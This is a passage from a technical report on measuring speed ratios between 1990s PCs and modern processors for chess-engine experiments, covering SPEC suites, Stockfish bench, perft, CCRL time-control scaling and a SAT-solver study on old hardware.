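If the chess engine itself runs on both processors, timing it on one core of each gives the speed ratio the experiment needs. Otherwise the experimenter has to estimate the ratio from smaller programs that do the same kinds of work.

### The procedure

SPEC, the nonprofit organisation that publishes the CPU 2026 suite, expects a useful benchmark to define its work strictly, produce a number, give similar results each time, and run on many systems. The numbers should be comparable between systems. There should also be a check that the program has done the work correctly, and rules about which hardware, software and tuning to allow. For two processors, this leads to the following steps:

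1. Choose the calibration workloads. If the engine won't run on one of the machines, choose several small programs that each resemble a part of its work.
2. Fix the source code, the input and the amount of memory, and decide which compilers and settings to allow.
3. Run each program on both machines and compare the output with a known answer.
4. Time at least three runs on each machine and take the median.
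5. Divide the old machine's time by the new machine's time.

SPEC calculates its own scores with the same division. Its reference machine, a server with an Ampere eMAG processor from 2019, took 37,556 seconds to run an Othello program. Another machine took 2,956 seconds, so it scored 12.7. The choice of reference machine doesn't affect how two other machines compare, because the reference time cancels when we divide one score by the other.

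Several of these steps guard against common mistakes that SPEC lists. A program that hits an error might finish in half the time because it did only half the work, so someone has to check the answers. A benchmark may spend most of its time setting up, which can be found only by measuring where the time goes. A small change to a well-known benchmark can make its results useless for comparison with anyone else's. A collection of low-level operations may not represent the real program, so SPEC prefers benchmarks derived from real applications.

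SPEC publishes "base" results for people who want a simple build and "peak" results for people willing to put more effort into tuning the compiler settings. A chess experimenter could also report one ratio with plain settings and another with the best settings for each machine. The two ratios could differ considerably, as they did for Stockfish's neural-network version on the i9.

Timings of a single-core engine vary much less between runs. OpenBenchmarking's *crafty 1.3.0*, which collects public timings of Hyatt's engine, gives an average standard deviation of 0.3%.

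### Bench and perft

Stockfish and Crafty have a built-in "bench" command, which searches a fixed list of positions and reports how long it took. In SPEC's version of Stockfish, the user specifies the hash table size, the number of threads, the search depth, a file of positions and the evaluation method.

On one thread, the node count serves as a check on the output. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells developers to use the total node count that bench reports, such as 4,190,940, as their version's signature.

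SPEC's version of Stockfish would be no use on a 1995 computer, because its timed searches use a 1,600 MB hash table. SPEC also removed processor-specific code or replaced it with portable code, so its version may run more slowly than the Stockfish used in matches. To calibrate an old machine, the experimenter should run an ordinary bench on both computers with a hash table of a few megabytes.

It can also be hard to choose a run length that suits both processors. Stockfish 10's bench takes about two seconds on an Intel i7-4770K from 2013. Other versions of Stockfish search roughly 6,000 nodes a second on a 75 MHz Pentium, and at that speed the same bench would take 11 minutes. A search that lasted a minute on the i7 would take more than five hours on the Pentium. It is easier to keep the short search and repeat it many times on the faster machine.

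Perft, short for "performance test", is much simpler than a chess search. It counts every sequence of legal moves of a given length, without evaluating any positions. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Perft Results* lists these counts from the starting position:

| Half-moves | Sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,902 |
| 4 | 197,281 |
| 5 | 4,865,609 |
| 6 | 119,060,324 |

Every correct perft program must get these numbers on any processor. It is also short enough to write for a machine that can't run Stockfish.

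But two programs can both get the right answer without doing the same work. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a common shortcut in which the program counts the legal moves at the last half-move without playing them on its internal board. For six half-moves, this means playing about 5 million moves instead of 124 million. Another shortcut is to store the counts for positions already seen and reuse them. Both machines must therefore run the same source code, and a perft time from an old magazine or forum is of little use unless we know how the program worked.

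Perft also covers only part of what an engine does. It tests move generation and, depending on the program, making and unmaking moves. It does not evaluate positions, and without the second shortcut it does not use a large table in memory. An experimenter needs other workloads to test these, such as a program that repeatedly evaluates a fixed set of positions and one that reads from random places in a large table.

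### How testers equate their computers

CCRL, a group of volunteers who have rated chess engines since 2005, uses bench to combine games from different computers in one list. For many years its reference machine was an AMD Athlon running at 2.4 GHz, on which each engine had 40 minutes for every 40 moves. Each tester ran the bench of Crafty 19.17, which took 48 seconds on the Athlon. The time for 40 moves on the tester's own computer was then, according to CCRL,

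minutes = 40 × (seconds for the Crafty bench) / 48.

A computer that took 55 seconds would get 45.8 minutes, which the tester rounded to 46. Everyone had to use the same executable file, since a version built with another compiler might run faster or slower. It was a 32-bit program that used one core, even on computers with several.

Clock rates would have misled the testers. One user's 2 GHz Pentium M took 50 seconds, while his 3 GHz Pentium 4 took 68.

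In January 2020, CCRL adopted the i7-4770K as its reference and changed the official time from 40 minutes to 15. It later replaced Crafty with Stockfish 10. In Banks's *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)* (2020), a tester explained that the new bench takes 2,054 milliseconds on the i7 and always searches 3,939,338 nodes. The formula is now

minutes = 15 × (milliseconds for the Stockfish bench) / 2,054.

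Banks, who runs many of the tests, said in *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (8th February 2020)* (2020) that ratings from before and after the change were equivalent. The Crafty bench roughly confirms this for the long games. A contributor to *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* reported that it took 17 seconds on an i7 of the same generation, which the old formula converts to 14.2 minutes.

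The conversion was less exact for fast games. Four minutes on the Athlon correspond to a minute and a half on the i7, but CCRL made it two because much of the software for running matches accepts only whole minutes. In Simon's *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware*, one contributor pointed out that a tester would round anything from 1.5 to 2.5 minutes to two. Two computers could therefore differ in speed by 67% and still use the same time control. A tester replied that most engines perform similarly at short and long time controls, so the effect on ratings should be small. That is a reasonable defence for a rating list, where both players in a game get the same time, but it would not help someone who wanted to use the list to convert computing between machines.

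The same discussion raised a problem with engines that run on graphics cards. The formula gives them more minutes when the tester's main processor is slow, however fast the card is.

The Swedish list rates each program together with the machine it ran on, without scaling thinking time, and uses game results to connect old machines to new ones. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke lists a series of machines that starts with a 90 MHz Pentium and includes a 200 MHz Pentium and a 1.2 GHz Athlon. He attributes the whole series to CCRL, but its early machines predate CCRL by years and probably belong to the Swedish list. Games measure a computer's speed much less directly than timing a program does, because their results also depend on how much extra time helps the engine.

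Fishtest, the network that tests changes to Stockfish, runs on thousands of volunteers' processors. Its worker program runs Stockfish's bench on each computer before playing and scales the time control to the result, so a slower computer gets more seconds per game. The worker also compiles both versions of the engine for the volunteer's processor, according to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*.

This works well for two nearly identical versions, which gain about equally from any processor, but less well for comparing the neural-network version with the older classical one. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that this comparison is "very sensitive to the hardware mix", with a larger gap in Elo when many of the computers have AVX-512, a set of wide vector instructions that mainly help the neural network. Fishtest also flags computers whose results deviate unusually far from the average, which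 can reveal a faulty computer but not a bias that many computers share.

Other testers have used similar methods. In *Testing against sf7 and timing*, the operator of a site that tests new Stockfish versions said he had set time controls from regular bench runs when his servers differed. He planned to stop once they were all identical. In *Testing using many computers and architectures*, a discussion Grant started, Hyatt explained that he adjusted the time control for each class of machine.

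In *Hardware oblivious testing*, a contributor called Don proposed a better method for engines that differ from each other. The tester measures how many nodes per second each program searches on a reference machine, then times the program by nodes searched instead of seconds. If Rebel searched 20,000 nodes a second on the reference machine, its clock would advance by one second for every 20,000 nodes on any other computer. H. G. Muller replied that XBoard, a program for running engine matches, could already do this.

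With a 1995 Pentium as the reference machine, Don's method would give each engine its own conversion, avoiding the error that arises when a modern processor speeds up two engines by different factors. Someone would still have to get both engines running on the Pentium once. Like Christiano's nodes per move, the method also depends on a steady node rate. If an engine searches faster in endgames, its clock will run too fast there.

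### hippke's nodes per move

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke wanted to know how many nodes Stockfish 8 had searched per move to earn its CCRL rating of 3302. He calculated it in four steps:

1. Stockfish 8 searches 721,000 nodes a second on a 2.2 GHz Athlon.
2. CCRL's Athlon ran at 2.4 GHz, so he raised the speed to 777,000.
3. The time control was 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 900 / 40 = 22.5 seconds per move.
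4. Multiplying the two gives 777,000 × 22.5 = 17.5 million nodes per move.

He then measured his own computer with bench. In his simplified example, it searches 7.8 million nodes a second, so it needs 2.24 seconds to search 17.5 million nodes and 90 seconds for a game of 40 moves. He then had Stockfish play against itself with half that time, and kept halving the time until it allowed only about 4,300 nodes per move.

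The second step is sound, because the two Athlons are closely related. Exact scaling would give 787,000, but a difference of 1% is unimportant.

The third step seems to be wrong, apparently because hippke combined the speed of the old reference machine with the time control of the new one. Banks's *Stockfish 10 64-bit Gauntlet for CCRL 40/40* gives the list's conditions in December 2018 as 40 moves in 40 minutes on the Athlon, or "about 15 minutes on a modern Intel CPU". An engine on the Athlon therefore had 60 seconds per move, enough for 46.6 million nodes, which is 2.7 times hippke's figure. The i7's bench result supports the higher number. Stockfish 10 searches 1.92 million nodes a second on the i7, or 43 million in the 22.5 seconds per move that 15 minutes allows.

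Since hippke's games actually used 17.5 million nodes per move, the correction affects the rating he started from. Stockfish 8 would be somewhat weaker than 3302 with that many nodes, and every rating on his curve would fall by the same amount. His first halving of the nodes lowered the rating by 14 Elo, though he played only 100 games. The correction would be about 20 Elo at that rate, or about 100 at the 73 Elo per doubling from the Stockfish developers' test.

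The bench result also gives a more exact correction to hippke's figure of 36.8 million nodes per move for CCRL's fast games. That figure is apparently based on the speed of all four cores. On one core, Stockfish 10 would search 7.7 million nodes per move, about a fifth as many.

Both mistakes come from combining numbers that describe different conditions, not from the benchmark itself. Such numbers are easy to combine when a speed, a time control and a rating come from separate web pages. An experimenter can prevent this by recording the machine, the number of threads and the engine version next to every figure.

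### Estimating a ratio from several workloads

Simple workloads can put limits on an engine's speed ratio even if the engine has never run on the old processor. Let f_i be the share of its running time on the old machine that would go to work of type i, such as generating moves or looking up the hash table. Let r_i be the speed ratio for that type of work. Whatever took a share f_i of the old time will take f_i / r_i on the new machine. Adding up all the types gives the new running time as a fraction of the old one, which is 1 divided by the engine's speed ratio s:

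1/s = f_1/r_1 + f_2/r_2 + … = Σ f_i / r_i.

The shares add up to 1, so s is a kind of average (the weighted harmonic mean) of the individual ratios. It can't be smaller than the smallest r_i or larger than the largest.

As a made-up example, say that an engine on the old machine spends 70% of its time on calculations that speed up 400 times and 30% waiting for memory, which speeds up 60 times. Then

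1/s = 0.7/400 + 0.3/60 = 0.00175 + 0.005 = 0.00675,

and s is about 148. This is much closer to 60 than one might expect, because the slow part dominates on the new machine. Waiting for memory took 30% of the time on the old one and takes 74% on the new.

If we knew only the two ratios, s could be anywhere between 60 and 400. Even a rough estimate of the shares narrows this range a lot. If memory took between 20% and 40% of the old time, s would lie between 188 (at 20%) and 122 (at 40%).

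It matters which machine the shares come from. Most people would measure them on the new machine, where good tools are available. Writing g_i for those shares, the formula becomes

s = Σ g_i × r_i.

In the example, this is 0.26 × 400 + 0.74 × 60, which again comes to about 148. Using the new machine's shares in the first formula would give 77, and using the old machine's shares in the second would give 298. Either mistake puts the result off by about a factor of two, which is as much as the total error Christiano hoped to stay within.

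The formula is exact if each r_i is the ratio for that part of the engine itself, and if the parts run one after another. With ratios from separate benchmark programs it is an approximation, which can fail in several ways:

- The engine does something that none of the benchmarks covers. If that work speeds up 1,000 times, the engine's ratio may be higher than the largest benchmark ratio.
- A modern processor calculates while it waits for memory, so the times overlap and don't simply add up.
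- A benchmark that runs alone has the whole cache to itself. Inside an engine, the same routine has to share the cache with the hash table and the evaluation.
- The compiler uses vector instructions for the engine but not for the benchmark, or the other way round.
- The engine searches a different number of nodes on the two machines, for example because one has a smaller hash table.

Petersen's measurements in *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament* show that relying on one benchmark can be misleading. He ran Stockfish directly on a laptop and in a program on the same laptop that emulates an older Macintosh. Perft took 21.7 seconds on the laptop and 879 seconds in emulation, a ratio of 40. Bench took 6.5 and 360 seconds, a ratio of 55. Perft alone would have underestimated the ratio for a real search by more than a quarter. Part of the difference may be due to the version,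 since he used Stockfish 12 for perft and Stockfish 13 for bench. If move generation really is 40 times slower in emulation, some other part of the search must be more than 55 times slower.

### Emulated computers

An emulator lets an experimenter run old software without an old computer. Petersen's emulated Macintosh Quadra 800, with a Motorola 68040 processor, ran a complete Linux system and a version of Stockfish compiled for that processor. Stockfish searched 3,766,422 nodes in the bench, the same number as on the laptop. The match confirmed that the program worked correctly on a very different type of processor.

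The ratio of 55 between the running times compares the laptop with an emulator, so it isn't a direct measure of a real Quadra. The emulated machine reported a speed of 900 MHz, while Petersen put the original's at around 30 MHz. He tried to slow Stockfish to about 90 MHz by giving it 10% of the laptop's processor time, but this slows every kind of work by the same factor. On a real 68040, a multiplication or a memory access might be much slower or faster, relative to other operations, than in the emulator.

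An emulator can also run too slowly. Stockfish played two dedicated chess computers, which were also emulated, and the laptop could run one of them, the Tasc R30, at only 65% of its proper speed. Petersen compensated by adjusting the time control.

Some emulators count the clock cycles the original processor would have needed. The experimenter can then time the program by the emulated clock instead of real time. The speed ratio will be only as accurate as the emulator's model of the old processor, including its cache and memory. One way to test the model is to emulate a machine that still exists and run perft on both the emulator and the real machine.

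### A study that used old hardware

Researchers can also use working computers from both periods. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested solvers this way on SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It compared three new solvers on a computer from 1999 (a 467 MHz Pentium III) with three old solvers on a computer from 2019 (a 3 GHz Intel Xeon). Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

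They also ran the new solvers on the new computer and the old solvers on the old one. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The teams tied at 124 when a problem counted as solved if any member of the team solved it. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had been at least as important as better hardware.

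MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer, but on the old computer it was the worst of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that the solver's data structures and tuning for modern hardware contributed. This looks like Christiano's third factor, adaptation to new computers, which a test on modern hardware alone would not have revealed.

Comparing the times for problems that the same solver finished on both computers would give their speed ratio. The table does not give this ratio. Grasp solved only three more problems on the new computer, but it may still have run much faster there. If a solver finishes some problems in seconds and would need years for the rest, even a hundredfold speedup will hardly change the number it solves in 15 minutes.

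Fichte and colleagues did not check the solvers' answers, so a wrong answer could count as a solution. This is a real risk with old programs. Old solvers compiled for 64-bit systems often crashed or solved fewer problems than the 32-bit versions, so the team used the 32-bit versions. An old chess engine recompiled for a modern processor could fail in the same way. Comparing its perft counts or node totals with those of the original would be a quick test.

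Old software was hard to find and to run. The source code of the solver siege seems to be lost, though its executable files still work. Another solver, BerkMin, survived only as a file that depended on an old system library and would not run on a modern version of Linux. Fichte and colleagues recommend keeping source code, or executable files that need as few other components as possible.

Fichte and colleagues had collected machines dating back to 1995, but could not use the oldest. The version of Linux they chose needs at least a Pentium II, which would rule out the Pentium that Fritz used in 1995. They also wanted at least 1 GB of memory, and a Pentium II could use only 512 MB. The old computer ran a 2019 operating system and the solvers were built with a recent compiler, so some of the software progress in the result is due to better compilers. That seems fair for SAT, as they argue,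 but a chess experimenter who wants to measure progress in engines alone should compile the old engine with the same compiler as the new one.

Calibrating the old computer with bench and perft takes an afternoon. A solver needs at most 50 hours for all 200 problems, while 10,000 chess games at ten minutes each would take the old computer ten weeks.

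## Can general benchmark suites link processors decades apart?

An experimenter without a working computer from 1995 can look up how fast one was at the time. SPEC has collected benchmark results since 1989, but it has replaced its test programs six times, so a 1995 processor and a current one usually have no scores from the same SPEC suite. People link the suites through machines that have results in both an old one and a new one. This gives a rough estimate for two specific processors, but it can be badly wrong about the progress of the average computer. Two published histories of that progress differ by a factor of ten over the same 16 years.

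### How SPEC calculates a score

The first SPEC suite had ten programs. Four worked mainly with whole numbers, as chess engines do: a compiler, an interpreter for the language Lisp and two tools for designing logic circuits. SPEC scores such "integer" programs separately from scientific calculations. According to *The SPEC Benchmarks* (Munafo, 2025), SPEC keeps replacing the programs because newer computers handle bigger tasks and people find new uses for them.

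| Suite | Integer programs | Reference machine | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 4 | VAX-11/780, 5 MHz | – |
| 1992 | 6 | VAX-11/780, 5 MHz | – |
| 1995 | 8 | Sun SPARCstation 10/40, 40 MHz | – |
| 2000 | 12 | Sun Ultra 5/10, 300 MHz | Crafty |
| 2006 | 12 | Sun Ultra Enterprise 2, 296 MHz | Sjeng |
| 2017 | 10 | Sun Fire V490, 2.1 GHz | Deep Sjeng |
| 2026 | 14 (rate), 13 (speed) | Lenovo HR330A with Ampere eMAG | Stockfish (rate only) |

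After dividing the reference machine's time by the tested machine's time for each program, SPEC combines the n ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the nth root:

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).

An invented example with two programs shows why SPEC doesn't use an ordinary average. These are the running times in seconds:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
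| Computer A | 10 | 40 |
| Computer B | 5 | 10 |
| Reference machine P | 100 | 100 |
| Reference machine Q | 20 | 400 |

With P as the reference, A's ratios are 10 and 2.5, so its score is √25 = 5. B's ratios are 20 and 10, so its score is √200 = 14.1. With Q as the reference, A scores √20 = 4.5 and B scores √160 = 12.6. B is 2.83 times as fast as A with either reference, because the reference times cancel and leave √(2 × 4), where 2 and 4 are B's speedups over A on the two tests. Ordinary averages of the ratios would make B 2.4 times as fast with P and 3.7 times as fast with Q.

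The choice of programs still matters, because B is twice as fast as A on one program and four times as fast on the other, and a chess engine could resemble either. Munafo gives a real example from the 2006 suite. A Sun Blade 1000 scored 3.12 overall and 3.51 on the chess program. An AMD-based Shuttle SN25P, running two copies of each program, scored 17.5 overall and 24.0 on chess. Per copy, the Shuttle was therefore 2.8 times as fast as the Sun overall, but 3.4 times as fast on chess. Part of the gap may come from the two copies competing for memory, which probably slowed some of the other programs more than the chess program.

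SPEC's "speed" and "rate" scores are also easy to confuse. A speed test runs one copy of each program, but in recent suites that copy may use many threads. SPEC (2026) added more parallel code to the integer speed programs in its latest suite, released on 5 May, and raised their memory use from 16 GB to 64 GB. A rate test runs as many copies as the tester chooses, with one thread each. A rate result with one copy is therefore the better measure of a single core's speed.

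### Linking two suites

Suppose computer A has a score only in the old suite, C has one only in the new suite, and B has both. Then

speed of C relative to A ≈ (B's old score / A's old score) × (C's new score / B's new score).

If processor A scored 4 in the old suite, B scored 40 in the old suite and 2 in the new one, and C scored 10 in the new one, then B is about 10 times as fast as A and C is about 5 times as fast as B, which makes C about 50 times as fast as A. But another linking machine might have scored 40 in the old suite and 2.5 in the new one, which would make C only about 40 times as fast as A.

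Munafo links each suite to the next through the new suite's reference machine, whose score in the new suite is fixed by definition. The SPARCstation 10/40 has an integer score of 50.2 in the 1992 suite and 1 in the 1995 suite, so dividing a 1992 score by 50.2 converts it to the 1995 scale. Similarly, 12.1 in the 1995 suite corresponds to 100 in the 2000 suite, and 116 in the 2000 suite corresponds to 1 in the 2006 suite.

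However, a single machine used to link two benchmarks can be unusual. Dhrystone MIPS and the 1989 SPEC integer suite both give the VAX a value of 1, but the VAX was unusually slow at Dhrystone, so across 32 computers the Dhrystone figure was on average 1.39 times the SPEC score. Munafo also found that the factor for converting scientific scores from the 2000 suite to the 2006 suite would be 171 based on a Pentium 4, compared with 147 based on the reference machine.

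Using every machine that has both scores is safer. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, tried two ways to do this. The first multiplies every old score by the same number, the geometric mean of all the new-to-old ratios. The second uses a regression, so the conversion can depend on the old score and on details such as clock rate and the number of cores. The single number explained 78% of the variation in new scores for the 1995 to 2000 link, 70% for 2000 to 2006 and 83% for 2006 to 2017. The regression did better on the first two links (89% and 74%) and slightly worse on the third (80%). Wang and colleagues chose the single number because it was much simpler.

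Getting from the 1995 suite to the 2026 suite takes four links. If each is off by 20% in a random direction, the combined error is typically a factor of 1.2^√4 = 1.44. If all four err in the same direction, it is 1.2⁴ = 2.07, which exceeds Christiano's factor of two.

SPEC says no formula converts 2017 scores to 2026 scores. The suites differ in their code, data, rules and calculations, and in the parts of the hardware they test. SPEC's graphs of machines with both scores show some correlation, which it calls "far from perfect". According to Li and colleagues, only three of the 19 integer programs in the 2026 suite have predecessors in earlier suites, and even these are substantially new programs under old names. The new rate programs also miss the instruction cache about six times as often as the old ones, so a processor with a larger one will gain more in the new suite.

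SPEC gave much the same answer about the 2000 and 2006 suites, but that doesn't rule out an approximate link. Munafo argues that consecutive suites agree quite well in practice, because most computers have a sensible balance of processor speed, cache and memory. SPEC encouraged running the 2006 suite on older machines for historical perspective. The latest transition should also produce useful links, because three months after the 2026 suite came out, SPEC began requiring a 2026 result alongside every new 2017 result submitted for publication on its website.

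### Two histories that disagree

In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), the programmer Jeff Preshing linked the 1995, 2000 and 2006 suites to see how much growth in single-threaded performance had slowed. He used 5,052 integer results from 715 processor models and drew a line by eye through the results for Pentium, PowerPC, Athlon and Core processors to represent mainstream computers. On this line, performance rose 28-fold from 1996 to 2004, or 52% a year, and 4.6-fold in the next eight years, or 21% a year.

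Preshing first had to deal with compilers that automatically spread a program across several cores. Dropping every result that used this feature would have left none for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7, so he removed some of the programs instead. According to *analyze-spec-benchmarks* (Preshing, 2012), the description of his scripts, he looked for the result in which each program most exceeded the machine's average, then removed the six programs with the largest excesses.

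The most notorious of these parallelised programs was libquantum, which simulates a quantum computer. Munafo notes that its ratio could be 70 times the average of the others. With 12 programs in the 2006 suite, this alone would raise a score by a factor of 70^(1/12) = 1.42. Preshing found that keeping all the affected programs raised most 2006 scores by no more than 25%. Keeping them also altered the conversion factors, so the overall trend barely changed.

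In March 2026, Jones published a longer history, *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s*, on his blog Shape of Code. He linked the suites from 1992 to 2017 by fitting models to machines with scores from two suites. SPEC has no electronic copies of its 1992 results, so he used ones that other people had preserved. He found annual growth of 26.2% for the 1992 suite, 25.9% for 1995, 14.2% for 2000, 13.9% for the 2006 suite (which he dates to 2007) and 10.5% for 2017. He estimated that the average desktop computer of 2025 was just over 100 times as fast as that of 1992.

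To compare the two histories, we can apply each of Jones's rates from the date he gives for the suite until the next one:

| Period | Preshing | Jones's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 28 | 4.3 |
| 2004–2012 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 1996–2012 | 129 | 12 |

The totals differ by a factor of almost 11, mostly because of disagreement about the years before 2004. Jones's rates multiply to about 130 from 1992 to 2025, which agrees with his "over 100 times", so applying them in this way does not cause the difference.

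The choice of computers may explain some of the gap. Preshing followed mainstream processors, while Jones wanted the average "desktop'ish" machine. In the 1990s, many SPEC results came from workstations that cost $10,000 or more. Preshing found that these were up to eight times as fast as mainstream computers on scientific calculations until 2002. A sample that begins with workstations and ends with ordinary PCs will leave out the progress PCs made in catching up.

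But Wang and colleagues also used SPEC's general collection of results, and the growth they found looks like Preshing's. Their fitted trend doubled four times between July 1997 and March 2004, or about 51% a year, and twice more by November 2010, or about 23% a year. Growth before mid-1997 is less informative because their formula forces very rapid doubling at the start. Workstations in the sample are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

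A more likely cause is the way Jones converted scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the growth rate within a suite unchanged, but a regression can change it. If the fitted conversion raised each score to the power of 0.8, growth of 52% a year would become 40% (1.52^0.8 ≈ 1.40). After three such conversions, from the 1995 suite to the 2017 suite, it would be 24%, close to Jones's 25.9%. The exponent is invented, and the real cause may be different, but regressions on noisy data tend to flatten trends.

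Results from individual machines also support Preshing. A Dell with a 133 MHz Pentium scored 177.9 in the 1992 suite in December 1995, which Munafo's factors convert to 0.25 in the 2006 suite. Preshing gives 8.1 for a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 from February 2004, about 32 times the Dell's score, while Jones's rates would predict less than five times. Chess engine results also support Preshing. In Dailey's comparison, the old commercial engine Rebel ran 107 times as fast on a 2010 processor as on a 90 MHz Pentium, while Jones's rates from 1995 to 2010 multiply to only about 12. The 2010 processor was the fastest desktop chip of its time, but that can hardly explain the ninefold difference between these figures.

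Preshing's history is therefore much more credible for home computers in the 1990s. An experimenter can avoid the problem by linking the scores of two specific processors, as with the Dell and the Pentium 4, instead of multiplying growth rates.

### Work that grows with the computers

Munafo advises allowing a factor-of-two margin on converted scores. By his conversion, a 2.8 GHz Intel Core 2 is about 28 times as fast as the Sun Ultra 5/10, but he would say only that it is probably 15 to 60 times as fast on work of a size suited to the Sun. His margin matches Christiano's, but it is a judgement, not a measured error. This comparison also needs only one link, between the 2000 and 2006 suites.

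He also describes what he calls a paradox, that even if the Core 2 is 30 times as fast as the Sun, the Sun will be much more than 30 times slower than the Core 2. Both statements can be true because they are about different work. The Core 2 may run a program written for the Sun 30 times as fast, since that program fits in the Sun's memory. But a program written for the Core 2 may need more memory than the Sun has, in which case the Sun will be far slower or won't run it at all.

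This is a problem for any chain of suites. The first link compares computers on programs from the 1990s and the last on programs from the 2020s, so the final ratio is not the speed ratio of any one program. An old engine with a 4 MB hash table does the same small job on the old and new machines, so a chain of growing programs could overestimate its speedup. A modern engine that needs a lot of memory could have a higher ratio than the chain gives.

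Henning's direct test of the 1989 suite gives some idea of how large this effect can be. Munafo treats the 1989 and 1992 scores as equal, so his factors make the Core 2, which scored 23.8 in the 2006 suite, about 16,800 times as fast as a VAX. Henning estimated that one core of a 2021 Xeon was 17,826 times as fast as a VAX. The Xeon is about 12 years newer than the Core 2, and at Jones's growth rates for those years it should be about four times as fast. Munafo's factors would then make it close to 70,000 times as fast as a VAX, about four times Henning's figure.

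The two figures are not strictly comparable. Henning's includes scientific programs as well as integer ones, and he used a free compiler, while manufacturers usually tune their compilers for the test. He also had to edit the old source code and compile some programs for 32 bits. Still, the figures differ in the direction we would expect from Munafo's paradox. By 1992 the VAX was too small for the programs SPEC used, so it did poorly on them, which made newer machines look faster. Several of the 1989 programs are also so small that they gain little from a modern chip's large caches.

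### The chess programs

Since 2000, every suite has included a chess engine, and SPEC publishes each program's time separately, so chess results can be linked without the overall scores.

SPEC's *186.crafty* describes the engine in the 2000 suite, a version of Hyatt's Crafty. The engine searches five positions to fixed depths and runs on both 32-bit and 64-bit machines.

The 2006 suite replaced it with Sjeng 11.2, a free program that also plays chess variants. SPEC's *458.sjeng* (2006) says its programmers modified it to be more portable and to resemble the professional engines of the time. The modified program searches nine positions, again to fixed depths.

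SPEC's 2017 suite uses Deep Sjeng, the 2008 world champion in computer speed chess. SPEC's *531.deepsjeng_r* describes it as a rewrite of the older Sjeng, with bitboards, better evaluation and a search that discards more irrelevant moves. The rate version needs about 700 MB of memory, and the speed version about ten times as much.

The 2026 suite includes a modified Stockfish 15. The test runs the program three times on one thread, each time to a depth of 26. The first run searches six positions with classical evaluation, the second searches the same six with the neural network, and the third searches five more with the network. The positions come from well-known games, including one between Deep Blue and Kasparov. SPEC says it used more positions for the network because that was the faster method when it designed the test. Even in the network runs, Stockfish uses classical evaluation if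 one side is clearly winning.

SPEC also removed support for endgame tables, and replaced or disabled code written for particular processors, compilers or instruction sets. This lets the same source code run on very different machines, but the compiler has to generate the vector instructions that Stockfish's programmers would normally specify by hand. In the i9 tests, compiler settings changed the network's running time far more than that of classical evaluation, so each method's share of the total time depends on the compiler as well as the processor. Comparisons meant for chess should use the three separate times listed in the log.

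A chess-only chain would link Crafty to Sjeng, Sjeng to Deep Sjeng, and Deep Sjeng to Stockfish. It would avoid the differences between chess and other workloads, such as compilers, but the engines gain differently from new hardware. Suppose that moving from 32 to 64 bits speeds up Crafty by a factor of 1.6 and does nothing for the older Sjeng, which didn't use bitboards. If the machine that links the two has a 64-bit processor, the move to 64 bits is measured with Crafty, and the final ratio includes the gain. If it has a 32-bit processor, the move is measured with Sjeng, and the ratio leaves the gain out. The choice of linking machine would therefore change the final ratio by a factor of 1.6.

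The chain also can't begin in 1995, because that year's suite includes a program that plays Go but no chess engine. The two earlier suites have no game-playing programs.

The individual chess results are more useful without a chain. SPEC's published results give Crafty's time on many computers from the early 2000s. An experimenter can compile the same version for a modern processor, run the same five positions to the same depths, and divide the old time by the new one. This gives a speed ratio for a real engine over more than 20 years and requires neither a working old computer nor a link. The ratio includes any difference between the compilers, and it applies to Crafty, not to Stockfish. To extend the comparison to 1995, the experimenter still needs measurements of Crafty on both a Pentium and one of the computers in SPEC's list.

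## How large is the error between a 1990s home computer and a present-day one?

Seven ways of comparing a mid-1990s Pentium with one core of a current desktop processor give speed ratios from about 200 to 950, with a geometric mean of 420. All seven are within a factor of 2.3 of that mean, a slightly wider margin than the factor of two that Christiano hoped for. Clock rate alone gives a ratio of only 76, far below this range. The published chess speeds contain mistakes much larger than a factor of two.

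The old machine in this example is a 75 MHz Pentium, which has more measurements available than the 90 MHz model that Fritz ran on. Intel's *PENTIUM® PROCESSOR* (1997) rates the two models at 67 and 81, so the ratios for the 90 MHz model would be about 17% lower.

The new machine is one core of AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a 16-core desktop chip with a maximum clock rate of 5.7 GHz, according to TechPowerUp. AMD launched it in 2024 and used the same core design, Zen 5, in chips it released in 2025. Other current chips would give similar results. ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* reports single-core tests of chips from three manufacturers. On integer programs, an Arm core in an Nvidia chip was the fastest, about 10% faster than a Zen 5 core, and Intel's core was close to AMD's. But the Nvidia chip's slow cores were only about half as fast as its fast ones.

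### Stockfish on old PCs

Most of the Stockfish speeds for old PCs come from one forum contributor, hammerklavier, who got Stockfish 6 running on them in April 2017. The Pentium III speed comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, in which hippke collected figures from around the web.

| Processor | Nodes per second | Memory | Hash table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 386, 33 MHz | about 1,000 | 16 MB | 4 MB |
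| Intel 486, 33 MHz | 500, rising to 1,000 | 48 MB | 16 MB |
| AMD 5x86, 133 MHz | 1,400–2,000 | 48 MB | 16 MB |
| Intel Pentium, 75 MHz | 6,200–7,465 | 64 MB | 16 MB |
| Intel Pentium III, 500 MHz | 127,000 | – | – |

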